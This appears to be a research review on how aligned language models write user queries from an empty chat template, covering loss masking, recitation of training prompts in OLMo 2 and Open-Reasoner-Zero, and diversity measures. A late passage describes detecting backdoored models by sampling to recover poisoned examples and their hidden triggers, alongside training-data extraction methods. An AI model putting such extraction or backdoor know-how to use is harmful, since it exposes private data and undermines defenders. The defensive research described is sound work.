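Newer recipes contain more real messages, but these are still a minority. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, says the developers added more chat prompts from WildChat and replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones from GPT-4.1. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown of about 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, which include 302,406 WildChat prompts, or roughly one in seven, and 227,579 examples of tool use.

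Some training sets have no human-written prompts. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes GenQA as more than 10 million examples generated entirely by language models, and also lists the Magpie datasets as fine-tuning data. A model trained on such data may write queries that reflect the habits of the model that generated the data more than what people ask.

### What remains without the last step

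Some narrower claims are reasonable even if the queries don't show that a model contains information about its users. The model has a definite distribution over opening messages, which anyone with the weights can measure. That distribution is evidence about the model's training as a whole, from web pages to reinforcement learning. With the base model as well, a researcher can also identify which requests became more likely during post-training, as with the maths questions in Open-Reasoner-Zero.

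An aligned model has also learned what sort of text tends to fill the user's turn. In a recipe like Tulu's, that text reflects what the developers wanted the model to practise. For example, a model that often wrote attempts to get dangerous information might have had a lot of safety training, so these queries would not show that it expected its users to be malicious.

The model may still have learned a good deal about real users from its pre-training text, which could include articles about how people use chatbots and conversations that people have posted online. It might describe typical users quite well when asked directly, and infer a lot about one person from a single message, but still write maths problems when the user's turn is empty.

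## How a model learns to write queries when training scores only its answers

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model whole conversations, but many developers score only the assistant's turns. This practice, called loss masking, gives the model no direct training in writing user turns. Aligned models still often write them fluently when the input stops after the user header.

In a three-sentence remark, Xu and colleagues write that Magpie produces good queries "even when the instruction loss is masked during alignment", and they suggest an implicit memory of instructions as the reason. The remark includes neither the models' names nor a comparison between a model trained with the mask and one trained without it. The suggestion also leaves unexplained where such a memory would come from, since the mask removes the obvious source, which is training the model to predict the instructions.

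### What the mask removes

The loss is a number that training tries to reduce. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a token the model expected adds little and a surprising one adds a lot. For a query q₁, …, q_m and an answer a₁, …, a_n, the loss over every token is:

L_all = − Σᵢ log p(qᵢ | T_pre, q₁, …, qᵢ₋₁) − Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | T_pre, q, T_post, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

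The mask deletes the first sum:

L_masked = − Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | T_pre, q, T_post, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

In an example conversation, the user writes "Name a bird" and the assistant replies "A magpie". The conversation has six tokens if each word counts as one and the marker that ends the reply counts as another. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability | Loss with every token scored | Loss with the query masked |
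|---|---|---|---|
| "Name" | 0.01 | 4.61 | – |
| "a" | 0.30 | 1.20 | – |
| "bird" | 0.04 | 3.22 | – |
| "A" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "magpie" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| End-of-turn marker | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 12.94 | 3.91 |

The probability of "Name" matters most for Magpie, which samples the first word of a query from that prediction. With the mask on, this example's loss would be the same whether the model gave "Name" a probability of one in a hundred or one in a million.

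The share of tokens the mask removes depends on the dataset. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ratio of instruction length to answer length is 24.7 for a set of scientific texts and about 0.5 for Tulu V2, a general mix. A mask would remove about 96% of the tokens in the scientific set and about a third of those in Tulu V2.

The later stages of post-training don't directly train the model to write queries either. Direct preference optimisation and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) score only the model's replies.

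The model still reads the masked query to predict the answer. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that this unscored text affects how training changes the weights. Some indirect learning is therefore possible.

### Four possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model learned to write questions before post-training. Pre-training has no mask, so it trains the model to predict every word of the exam papers, forum threads and chat transcripts in its data. According to *Extracting alignment data in open models*, developers also increasingly add instruction and maths data before post-training, as happened with OLMo 2. If this explanation is right, a base model should write similar queries when given a familiar format. The aligned model's queries should also resemble questions from its earlier training more than the masked prompts in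 its post-training data.

A related explanation doesn't depend on chat data. A model could infer what is likely to follow the word "user" from interviews and plays, which label each speaker, and from manuals that describe what users want to do. If so, the queries should depend mostly on that word. Replacing it with "pupil" should produce homework questions, and replacing it with an invented word should make the queries much less like requests to an assistant.

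Training on answers could also change the model's predictions of queries, because the same weights produce both. *Extracting alignment data in open models* calls this accidental gradient alignment and sketches how it might work. Let θ stand for the weights and η for the size of a small training step that makes answer A more likely after query Q. The effect on the query is approximately:

log P(Q; θ′) ≈ log P(Q; θ) + η · ∇log P(A | Q; θ) · ∇log P(Q; θ)

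Each ∇ term is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. If the two directions point partly the same way, their dot product is positive and the query becomes more likely, even though the loss doesn't score queries. For example, a training step that makes "polynomial" more likely in answers may also make it more likely in queries.

The paper presents this as speculation, and the formula doesn't prove it. The product can be negative, and even when it is positive, Q may not gain more than other questions on the same subject. The idea does predict that the model would start writing different queries if a developer kept the training queries but replaced the answers with ones about another subject.

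The last possibility is that the mask fails to cover some of the user's text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends masking because scoring the prompt wastes training signal and can make a model memorise prompts. Its sample code finds the assistant header and scores what comes after it. That works for a single exchange, but in a longer conversation, a program that scored everything after the first assistant header would also score the user's second message. A model trained this way might open conversations with requests that sound like follow-ups, such as "Can you make it shorter?"

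Some developers score the queries on purpose. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 39.4 after fine-tuning on every token and 38.7 with the mask, so the developers left the mask off. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) tested intermediate settings on five models and got the best results with a low-to-moderate weight on prompt tokens. The developers of the model in the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) masked both the user's instructions and the control tokens. Queries from a model like Bielik would be harder to explain than queries from one whose training scored every token, so the training method is worth checking before looking for a subtle explanation.

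### Open-Reasoner-Zero and its training questions

The most surprising evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero applied PPO directly to a Qwen 2.5 base model, using maths questions with known answers. It used no supervised fine-tuning, so a faulty loss mask is unlikely to explain anything the model learned about the questions.

During this training, the program takes a question Q from the dataset and the model writes an answer O. A reward function checks the answer, and PPO then adjusts the weights to increase:

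Σₜ min(rₜ · Âₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ), where rₜ = π_new(Oₜ | Q, O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁) / π_old(Oₜ | Q, O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁)

Here rₜ is the ratio of an answer token's new probability to its old one, and Âₜ estimates how much better than expected the answer turned out. The clip function removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1. The question Q appears only as a condition, to the right of the vertical bars, so the objective doesn't reward the model for making Q itself more likely.

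*Extracting alignment data in open models* reports 100,000 samples drawn from the finished model, each prompted with the opening of its template, up to where the problem belongs. The model very consistently wrote a question, then a chain of reasoning, then an answer. Some of the questions matched training questions word for word. In the published example, the model exactly reproduces a training question that asks for the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2)/(2 + 3z), and solves it correctly. The paper refers to "a number of" such matches, so it is unclear how common they were.

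The researchers also compared the likelihood of the training questions before and after reinforcement learning, using thresholds spaced a factor of ten apart. Many questions became more likely, some by a factor of a million, from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. They add that this measure can miss subtler learning, since a model may pick up a style of question without making any particular polynomial likely.

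A millionfold increase in a question's likelihood can come from a modest increase at each token. For a 30-token question, the average probability per token (a geometric mean) only has to rise from 43% to 68%. The increase may not be due to memorisation. Reinforcement learning might have made the model more confident in general, or moved it toward competition maths, and either change could raise the likelihood of questions it had never seen. The published comparison covers only training questions. Repeating the calculation on similar questions from outside the training set would show how much of the increase was specific to the training questions.

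The questions can also enter the objective in a simpler way, when answers restate them. The answer in the polynomial example begins by restating the whole division. When an answer like that earns a reward, PPO makes the question's text more likely as part of the answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models memorised false statements from their own answers when reinforcement learning had reinforced those answers. The effect was strongest for questions with few correct attempts, because each success then gets a larger boost. If restated questions explain the Open-Reasoner-Zero result, its hardest questions might show the largest increases too.

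Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments make this explanation less convincing. They fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and put a secret four-digit code in each scored answer. When the input email also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and often couldn't recall it once it was removed, even after many repetitions. When the code was hidden from the input, the models had to predict it from the surrounding text, and later recall could become reliable. A model can likewise copy from the input when a maths answer restates its question. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may behave differently.

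Earlier research gave little reason to expect recitation here. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites work that found minimal evidence that models memorise reinforcement learning data. The researchers who ran the Open-Reasoner-Zero experiment say the mechanism isn't clear to them and leave it for future work.

To test whether the questions were useful, they trained their own model from the Qwen2.5-7B base on 57,000 questions, using Dr. GRPO, a variant of reinforcement learning. They drew 100,000 samples from this model, had Gemini 2.5 remove invalid, incomplete or incorrect ones, and picked 57,000 at random from the rest. A fresh copy of the base model, trained only on these, performed about as well as the first model on four maths benchmarks.

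This is good evidence that a model trained by reinforcement learning can write a usable set of maths problems. It is weaker evidence about where the problems came from. The comparison includes only two training sets, the original and the extracted one, so another collection of solvable problems might have worked just as well.

### Fine-tuning with and without the mask

Shi and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the loss included the instructions. They mainly used Llama 2 and an older model called OPT, with datasets ranging from about 1,000 to 326,000 examples. Scoring the instructions often improved task performance. With one set of 2,996 examples, it raised the average score over 18 language tasks from 46.58 to 48.95. Sampling from both models in a pair with the pre-query template would show directly what the extra loss terms add to the queries they write.

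*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tests whether an attacker can recover training queries from a fine-tuned model. In a test on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions, recovery became infeasible when the training loss excluded the queries.

This result counts against the idea that models easily memorise individual queries despite the mask. It is harder to apply to Magpie, where a query only has to be plausible, because a model could write reasonable questions without reproducing any from its training data. Near-exact copies can be rare even without a mask. In the main experiments of *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) trained models for three passes on 5,040 examples, scoring every token, then asked them for questions on about 400 maths and coding topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, one model reproduced 2.38% of its training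 questions almost exactly and another 1.90%.

The most likely explanation is that pre-training supplies most of the ability to write queries, and masked fine-tuning leaves it largely intact. Because the same weights produce queries and answers, training on answers may then shift the queries toward the answers' subjects. This explanation would also account for some apparent recitation of masked prompts, since a model may have seen the same questions earlier, when training scored every token. In OLMo 2, post-training examples were more likely to resurface when similar ones appeared in earlier training data. Open-Reasoner-Zero fits this explanation less well, at least until someone compares its training questions with unseen ones.

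### An experiment to separate the explanations

A controlled test could start with a base model whose training data are public, so researchers can check them for chat transcripts and question sets. They would write several thousand queries about something that doesn't exist, such as the care of an imaginary animal, and hold back half of them. Pre-training can't have taught the model about the animal, so any queries about it must come from fine-tuning.

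Each query would also contain its own random four-digit code. The answers would be about the animal but would never repeat the code or the query's wording, because otherwise the model could learn the query's text from a scored answer.

| Version of the model | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | Shows what pre-training alone produces |
| Fine-tuned with the mask | Shows what the model learns about queries from scored answers |
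| Fine-tuned with the mask, answers about another subject | Shows whether the content of the answers changes the queries |
| Fine-tuned with the mask, "user" replaced by an invented word | Shows how much depends on the role name |
| Fine-tuned on every token | Shows what scoring the queries adds |

If the base model never saw the template's special tokens in pre-training, it hasn't learned what they mean, and a poor result might reflect only that. The researchers should therefore also test it with a plain-text version of the template that uses an ordinary label such as "User:". Comparing the base model from before and after mid-training would help to separate general knowledge of the word "user" from the effect of instruction data added late in pre-training. To rule out a faulty mask, the researchers only need to list the tokens that their program scores.

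Researchers would sample queries from each version of the model using the pre-query template and count how many concern the imaginary animal. They would also compare the likelihoods of the training queries and the held-back queries. An increase in both would mean that the model had learned the subject, while a larger increase for the training queries would suggest memorisation.

The codes provide a more sensitive check. Schwarzschild and colleagues rank the true code among all 10,000 possible codes by likelihood and convert its rank r into a score called exposure:

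exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r

A code ranked first scores 13.29, and one in the middle of the ranking scores about 1. Exposure can show that a model has learned something about a code even if the model never writes it. But Schwarzschild and colleagues found that exposure depends on when a code appears in training and on which other codes are in the set, so the fine-tuned versions would need the same queries in the same order.

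If the model trained with the mask often wrote about the animal but ranked the codes no better than chance, it would have learned the subject from the answers without memorising the queries. High exposure for the codes would be much stronger evidence of accidental gradient alignment, because the codes appear only in text that training never scores.

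## Recited training prompts and newly composed ones

When an aligned model writes a query in the user's place, it may recite a prompt from its training data or compose a new one in a similar style. Recited prompts can expose private or proprietary text, while new ones reveal only what the model has learned about prompts in general.

Xu and colleagues did not establish how much of Magpie's output is recited, and nobody outside Meta can check because Llama 3's post-training prompts are private. *Extracting alignment data in open models* instead tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and concluded that models recite their training prompts. Its examples are convincing for some outputs, but it lacks the comparison needed to show how common recitation is.

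### Word for word, in substance, or new

Verbatim recitation repeats a training example word for word. Open-Reasoner-Zero did this when it wrote out a polynomial division from its training set.

Recitation in substance keeps the content of a training example but changes the wording or layout. For instance, OLMo 2 generated a question about which of two sentences was nonsensical, one about putting out a fire with petrol and the other about using water. The fine-tuning data contain the same pair of sentences, but in that prompt the user supplies the answer and asks for a question and reasoning to go with it.

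When a model composes a new query, it follows a learned pattern without repeating any particular example. OLMo 2 also wrote a question about how long a class had for a project that ran from 10 February to 30 June 2023. The closest fine-tuning example is a different problem, about how many hours a professor will spend reviewing his students' work. The search covered only the fine-tuning data, so the question could still come from an earlier stage of training.

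### When the training data come from templates

The petrol question is hard to classify as either recited or newly composed. Its opening, "Which of the following sentences is nonsensical?", appears word for word in another training example, about putting an elephant on a cupboard. The model seems to have joined that wording to the content of a different example, and the search found no example that contained both.

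Prompts with changed numbers are harder to classify as recited or new. In one output, Emily was 54 inches tall last year and grew 4 inches more than her brother, who grew 2. The training data has almost the same problem, but Emily has a sister instead of a brother and was 55 inches tall, which makes the answer 61 inches instead of 60.

Another output contains five short equations. Its layout has the same odd details as a training example, such as "Solve this plz." and a row of plus signs. The equations all differ from those in the example, and the model solved all five correctly. The output scored 0.95, so the paper counts it as memorised. The model clearly recited the layout, but it may have composed the equations itself.

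The fine-tuning data also include at least two versions of a task about rounding numbers to the nearest power of 2, with nearly identical instructions but different lists of numbers. If a dataset contained 1,000 versions of this task and the developers had held back one more, the held-back version would closely match the others even though the model had never seen it. A model that had learned the task could write a new version itself, and that version would match the others just as closely.

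Searching for exact wording doesn't settle whether a prompt was recited or newly composed. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette Choo and colleagues argue that the usual test for whether a text was in the training data is easy to game because it looks for shared runs of words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that the supposedly unseen texts included near-duplicates of training data, which a model has in effect seen. That reply leaves open how many numbers have to change in data built from templates before a near-duplicate becomes a new example.

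### The OLMo 2 experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. A program gives OLMo 2 the opening of its chat template, which consists of a start marker, a user tag and a line break. It samples an output at temperature 1 and repeats this many times.
2. An embedding model from Google, gemini-embedding-001, converts each of the roughly 939,000 fine-tuning examples into a vector. The question and answer go in as a single text, without special tokens.
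3. The same model converts each of OLMo 2's outputs into a vector.
4. The program compares each output with every training example and keeps the highest score.
5. If that score is above 0.95, the output counts as memorised.

The score for an output g is

s(g) = maxₓ e(g) · e(x)

where x ranges over the training examples and e(·) is a text's vector. All the vectors have length 1, so texts with vectors pointing in the same direction score 1. Many of the published outputs contain an answer as well as a question, so the scores don't measure the user's message alone.

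The researchers chose the threshold by hand after reading pairs of texts at different scores. The pairs they published illustrate the scale.

| Score | OLMo 2's output | Closest fine-tuning example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Price of sarees after two discounts | The same question, with mostly different answer options |
| 0.95 | Emily's height, starting from 54 inches | Emily's height, starting from 55 inches |
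| 0.94 | Number of people who shared a 16-slice pizza | Number of people who shared a 24-slice pizza |
| 0.90 | Cost of renting a car for a week, with a mileage fee | Cost of renting a car for six days, with insurance and a repair |
| 0.85 | Days between a project's start and deadline | Hours a professor needs to review projects |
| 0.75 | Which musical includes "September Song" | Who wrote "Send In the Clowns" |

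The Emily and pizza problems fall on opposite sides of the threshold, although both are familiar problems with new numbers. Texts that share only a general subject score 0.75, so a score that looks high on a scale from 0 to 1 may not indicate close similarity.

### One arithmetic question, scored two ways

In the paper's main example, OLMo 2 writes a five-option question about the value of y in (12)³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y. A training example words the question identically. Both versions give the correct answer, 5184, as option E, but their four wrong options differ. The embedding score for the two versions is 0.986.

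String matching compares the characters instead of the meaning. The normalised Levenshtein similarity of two texts is

1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer text)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. By this measure the two texts score 0.699, which is below 0.9, the threshold for approximate memorisation that the researchers adopted from Google's report on Gemini 2.5. The longer text has about 230 characters, so the score corresponds to roughly 70 edits.

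The paper attributes the low score mainly to the different answer options, but changing those takes only about 11 edits. Most of the other edits come from the layout. OLMo 2 states the answer before the explanation, while the training example puts it at the end, and the two use different introductory phrases. Moving even a short sentence takes many edits, because the program deletes it in one place and inserts it in another.

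The explanation is the best evidence of recitation. In the training example, the exponents have lost their formatting, so 6² appears as "62", and the denominators of two fractions come after the final result. OLMo 2 repeats this garbled working almost exactly, with one digit wrong. A model solving the problem from scratch would be very unlikely to make the same formatting errors.

The question about sarees is similar. OLMo 2 reproduces its ungrammatical wording and puts the correct price, 342 rupees, at option C, as in the training data. It then chooses option A, 338, though its working ends in 324, so it seems to have memorized the question better than it could solve it.

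### How much OLMo 2 seems to recite

The researchers drew 100,000 outputs from the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 for the string-matching test. Almost none scored 0.9 or higher on Levenshtein similarity or on a variant that counts a replacement as two edits. They then drew a million outputs for the embedding test and found a much higher rate of memorisation, and they estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation by a factor of at least 10. The paper shows the scores as histograms but doesn't state what percentage of outputs passed the embedding threshold.

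The factor of 10 comes from comparing thresholds on two unrelated scales, so a stricter embedding threshold or a looser string threshold would shrink it. It also includes outputs like the five equations, which put new numbers in an old template. The paper's summary on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, goes further than the experiment can support by saying that models leak "at least ten times more training data than previously believed". Still, a low string score is poor evidence that an output is new, because string matching misses some recitation, as the arithmetic question shows, and gives longer outputs lower scores.

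The researchers also measured coverage by searching in the other direction, finding the closest of the million outputs to each fine-tuning example. Some examples, particularly those that existed in several versions, had much closer matches than others.

Even a model that only recited training examples, picking one of the 939,000 at random each time, would reproduce only about two-thirds of them in a million outputs. But by the embedding measure, a single output can seem to cover many examples. For instance, one new rounding task would closely match every version of that task in the training data.

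The best match averaged 0.892 with the user tag after the start marker and 0.857 without it, over 1,000 outputs each. Both averages are below the threshold, though a group of outputs could still be near-copies if many others matched weakly. The higher average is close to the score of the car-rental pair in the table, two different problems with the same setting.

The researchers think this difference explains why Magpie works, but format could also explain it. The fine-tuning examples are questions with answers, while a model given only a start marker could also write an article or a story. A newly written question with an answer would probably match the fine-tuning data better than a newly written article, even if the model recited neither.

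### The missing comparison with unseen examples

The paper says that the outputs are "far closer to the alignment dataset" than one might expect, but it doesn't measure how close one should expect them to be. Every score compares an output with examples from the model's training data. The appendices add more matched pairs, but none involves similar examples held out of training.

An embedding score can't show why two texts match. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), which uses a similar measure with a threshold of 0.8, warns that the measure can't distinguish leaked training information from legitimate similarity in meaning. Loose matching also causes problems in research on books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a claim that a fine-tuned model can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, partly because the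 measure counts matches far shorter than the field usually requires.

Cooper and colleagues tested whether the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model had memorised Wikipedia passages by giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it continued with the exact text. They used 5,000 passages from the training period and, as a control, 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended. From the later passages, they calculated an upper limit on how often the test would wrongly flag unseen text as memorised.

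| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | Limit on false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, predictable wording could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. At 50 tokens it accounts for almost none, and the one later passage behind the 0.04% contained text from the training period. These percentages don't apply to embedding scores, but the same reasoning does. Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind co-wrote both this paper and the OLMo 2 study, so outside critics aren't the only ones calling for stricter controls.

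A suitable control for self-generated queries would split the fine-tuning data at random into two equal halves and train a model on one of them. For each output, a program would then look for the closest match in both halves:

s_seen(g) = max over seen examples of e(g) · e(x)

s_unseen(g) = max over unseen examples of e(g) · e(x)

If the model had learned only general patterns, the closest match would come from each half about 50% of the time. Suppose instead that the model recites a fraction m of its outputs, and that each of these matches the seen half best. The other outputs split evenly, so the seen half supplies the closest match with probability

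P = m + (1 − m)/2, which gives m = 2P − 1

For example, if the closest match came from the seen half 80% of the time, the estimated share of recitation would be 60%. The two halves must be the same size because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match.

If researchers split the data by assigning each example separately, the two halves would often contain different versions of the same problem, and the test would mainly measure whether the model remembered exact numbers and wording. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same half would instead test whether the model remembered the problem itself.

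An easier test could compare queries from the existing OLMo 2 models with new examples made the same way as their training prompts. The persona-based GPT-4o prompts would suit this test because researchers could generate more of them. Unused FLAN tasks would be a poor choice because OLMo 2 saw a lot of FLAN data before post-training.

No later study seems to have run such a comparison on queries sampled from a chat template. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) did something similar with diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. It compared 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were in the training data, with 10,000 from a spam-research dataset that was not. The models gave the Enron passages higher likelihoods. That suggests memorisation, but the two collections differ in style, which may explain some of the gap.

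### Retraining on the extracted examples

The researchers also tested whether the outputs could replace the original training data. They collected about 930,000 examples and filtered and processed them with Gemini 2.5. They then fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on the original data and another on the extracted data, using the same settings. The two datasets had a similar number of examples, but the extracted one had about 850 million tokens, compared with 1.3 billion in the original.

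| Benchmark | Main subject | Original data (%) | Extracted data (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | 73.77 | 78.47 | +4.70 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 51.10 | 55.29 | +4.19 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 49.44 | 51.61 | +2.17 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 59.45 | 59.23 | −0.22 |
| PopQA | Factual questions | 25.29 | 24.90 | −0.39 |
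| MMLU | Exam questions | 61.23 | 60.52 | −0.71 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 20.77 | 17.05 | −3.72 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 66.17 | 50.28 | −15.89 |

The paper describes the results as comparable except on IFEval, where the researchers suspect that the extracted set has too few relevant examples. The drop on MATH is also substantial, at 18% of the model's original score. The average across all eight tests fell by only 1.2 points.

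The gain on GSM8K is harder to explain by recitation, because training on a perfect copy of the original data should give about the same score. The extracted set may have contained more school-level problems, or Gemini's filtering may have removed poor answers. If the examples came from a fully post-trained OLMo 2, they could also reflect that model's later reinforcement learning on GSM8K, which the models in this comparison didn't undergo.

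The researchers draw a wider conclusion about distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. They say that if the original model recites its training data, the new model learns partly from that data too. This is probably true to some extent, but as in the reinforcement learning test, newly composed questions might have worked just as well.

A follow-up could replace every output above 0.95 with one on the same subject that matches less closely, then train again. If the scores did not drop, close copies would not be the main reason the extracted data work. That result might not reassure a developer worried about competitors, since a rival could gain most of the benefit of an expensive dataset without recovering any of the original prompts.

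### Private, proprietary and poisoned data

Security researchers have since used template sampling to look for poisoned training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied models that behave normally until a hidden trigger phrase appears in the input. They sampled from such models with the pre-query template and often obtained complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their scanner searches the outputs for likely triggers, so a defender doesn't need to know the phrase in advance.

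In tests on 12 poisoned versions of a small Microsoft model, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The models had trained on both, so the comparison lacks a control with unseen data. The trigger is stronger evidence of recitation, because a model is very unlikely to invent the exact arbitrary string that an attacker chose, even though it can compose a plausible maths problem from a pattern.

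Poisoned examples may be unusually easy to recover because many of them share a trigger. A private message that appears only once in the training data would probably be harder to extract. When Furukawa and Oprea tried to recover proprietary fine-tuning questions, naming a topic sometimes worked better than supplying typical opening words. But in one of these comparisons, using a normally fine-tuned model, topic prompts recovered only about 1% of the questions almost exactly.

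Sampling can also miss much of what a model has memorised. Using likelihoods, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage, even though the model received the preceding text. A pre-query template provides no such context, so a prompt's absence from a million queries is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

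Other methods don't rely on the template. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning to find signs of what the training data were about. For Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary chat model, the method mostly picked out structural tokens, which the researchers counted as false positives. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used another method to recover thousands of training examples from closed commercial models.

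When a model's training data is private, outsiders usually can't tell whether the model recited a query or composed it. For example, the Magpie dataset's message about a cup of coffee that seemed to have two colours could have come from a real person, an annotator inventing small talk, or Llama 3 itself. Meta could search its training data for the message, but readers of the dataset can't.

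## How diverse the self-generated queries are

A model that writes each query from scratch may still produce very similar queries. Xu and colleagues describe Magpie's queries as having "great diversity", which could mean that they rarely repeat, cover many topics, or are spread evenly across those topics. A set of queries can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own measure.

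### Measuring repeats, coverage and evenness

To look for repeats, a program can measure the distance from each query's vector e(q) to the closest other one in the set:

d(qᵢ) = min over j ≠ i of ‖e(qᵢ) − e(qⱼ)‖

A nearest-neighbour distance of 0 usually means the same text appears twice, and a very small distance suggests a paraphrase. The average distance falls as a set grows because each new query is another possible nearest neighbour, so two sets are comparable only at the same size.

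Coverage requires a reference set, such as messages from real users. One common measure, recall, is the share of reference messages that lie close to at least one generated query:

recall = (number of reference messages r with ‖e(r) − e(g)‖ ≤ ρ(g) for some generated query g) / (number of reference messages)

Here ρ(g) is the distance from g to its k-th nearest neighbour among the generated queries, so "close" means a smaller distance where those queries are tightly packed. The measure can overstate coverage when a set contains garbled text, because an isolated, meaningless query has a large ρ(g) and may count as covering messages that are nothing like it.

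For evenness, suppose that a share pᵢ of the queries falls into topic i. Two queries picked at random share a topic with probability Σpᵢ², called the collision probability. Its inverse is an effective number of topics:

N_eff = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

Twenty equally common topics give an effective number of 20. If one topic takes up 81% of the queries and the other 19 take up 1% each, the set still covers all 20 topics, but the effective number falls to 1.5.

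The Vendi score is a similar measure that doesn't need a list of topics. A program calculates the similarity of every pair of N texts, arranges the results in a matrix, divides it by N and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all the texts are identical, to the number of texts, when they are all unrelated. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that the absolute value depends on the embedding model, so a score of 200 means little without another score from the same embedding model.

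### Why a million queries can look free of repeats

Suppose that two queries drawn from a model match word for word with a probability of one in a billion. A million queries form about 500 billion pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is

n(n − 1)/2 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁹ = 500

Deleting the repeats would remove at most about 500 of the million queries, and a reader browsing the set would probably never notice a repeat. A sample of 10,000 queries would contain 0.05 matching pairs on average, so it would usually contain none.

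The low rate of repeats doesn't guarantee varied content, because a model can word the same theme in many ways. A model that chose evenly among ten themes, with 100 million equally likely wordings for each, would produce exact matches at this same low rate. So would a model that chose evenly among ten million themes, with 100 equally likely wordings for each.

The 500 matching pairs could come from a single query. If one question appeared 32 times, its copies would form 496 pairs, and every other query in the set could be unique. A duplicate rate is therefore much more useful when reported with a list of the repeated queries.

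Researchers with a model's weights can estimate these quantities without waiting for matches. If they sample at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, the collision probability is the average probability that the model assigns to its own samples:

Σ_q P(q)² = average of P(q) over the sampled queries

A few common queries can dominate this average, so the estimate needs a large sample. A steadier alternative is exp(average of −log P(q)), the effective number of wordings based on entropy, as in the Vendi score. No published study of Magpie seems to report either figure.

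### What Xu and colleagues measured

Xu and colleagues' main evidence on coverage is a plot of 10,000 queries from Magpie-Pro and 10,000 from each of three other datasets. They converted the queries into vectors and used a method called t-SNE to draw them as points on a plane. The Magpie-Pro points covered the areas occupied by the other three sets, and they conclude from this that Magpie-Pro has a broader or more diverse range of topics.

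A t-SNE plot is poor evidence that the queries are diverse. The method tries to keep close neighbours together, but it distorts larger distances and tends to spread out crowded groups, so an area on the page doesn't correspond to a fixed range of meaning. The edges of a cloud of points also don't show how many queries lie near them. A few hundred unusual queries could extend the cloud in every direction while most of the others dealt with a handful of themes.

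Other researchers have used the same kind of plot to reach similar conclusions about their own data. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2025) also sampled 10,000 instructions per dataset and used the same embedding model. Its dataset, SynthQuestions, covered the largest area, but the comparison didn't include Magpie. *LongMagpie* (2025), which has a model write queries after reading a long document, found that its queries were more dispersed than those in two other long-document datasets, though it plotted only 300 queries from each.

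The choice of competitors matters too, because all three baselines in the Magpie plot are synthetic:

- Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions that an OpenAI model wrote from 175 starting tasks.
- Evol-Instruct contains instructions that a model rewrote to make them more complicated.
- UltraChat consists of conversations written by ChatGPT, with Wikipedia entries used to widen the range of subjects.

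The paper trains models on WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of real conversations, but leaves both out of its coverage plot. So Magpie-Pro could easily cover a wider range of queries than the plotted sets and still miss much of what people ask.

Another chart shows the 20 most common main verbs in Magpie-Air's queries, each with its five most common objects. Xu and colleagues take it as a sign of broad coverage. But almost any large dataset would produce a chart with up to 100 verb-object pairs, and the chart doesn't show whether those pairs account for 5% of the queries or 80%.

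Their published histogram of nearest-neighbour distances covers Magpie-Air only after the removal of repeated queries, so it can't show how many there were.

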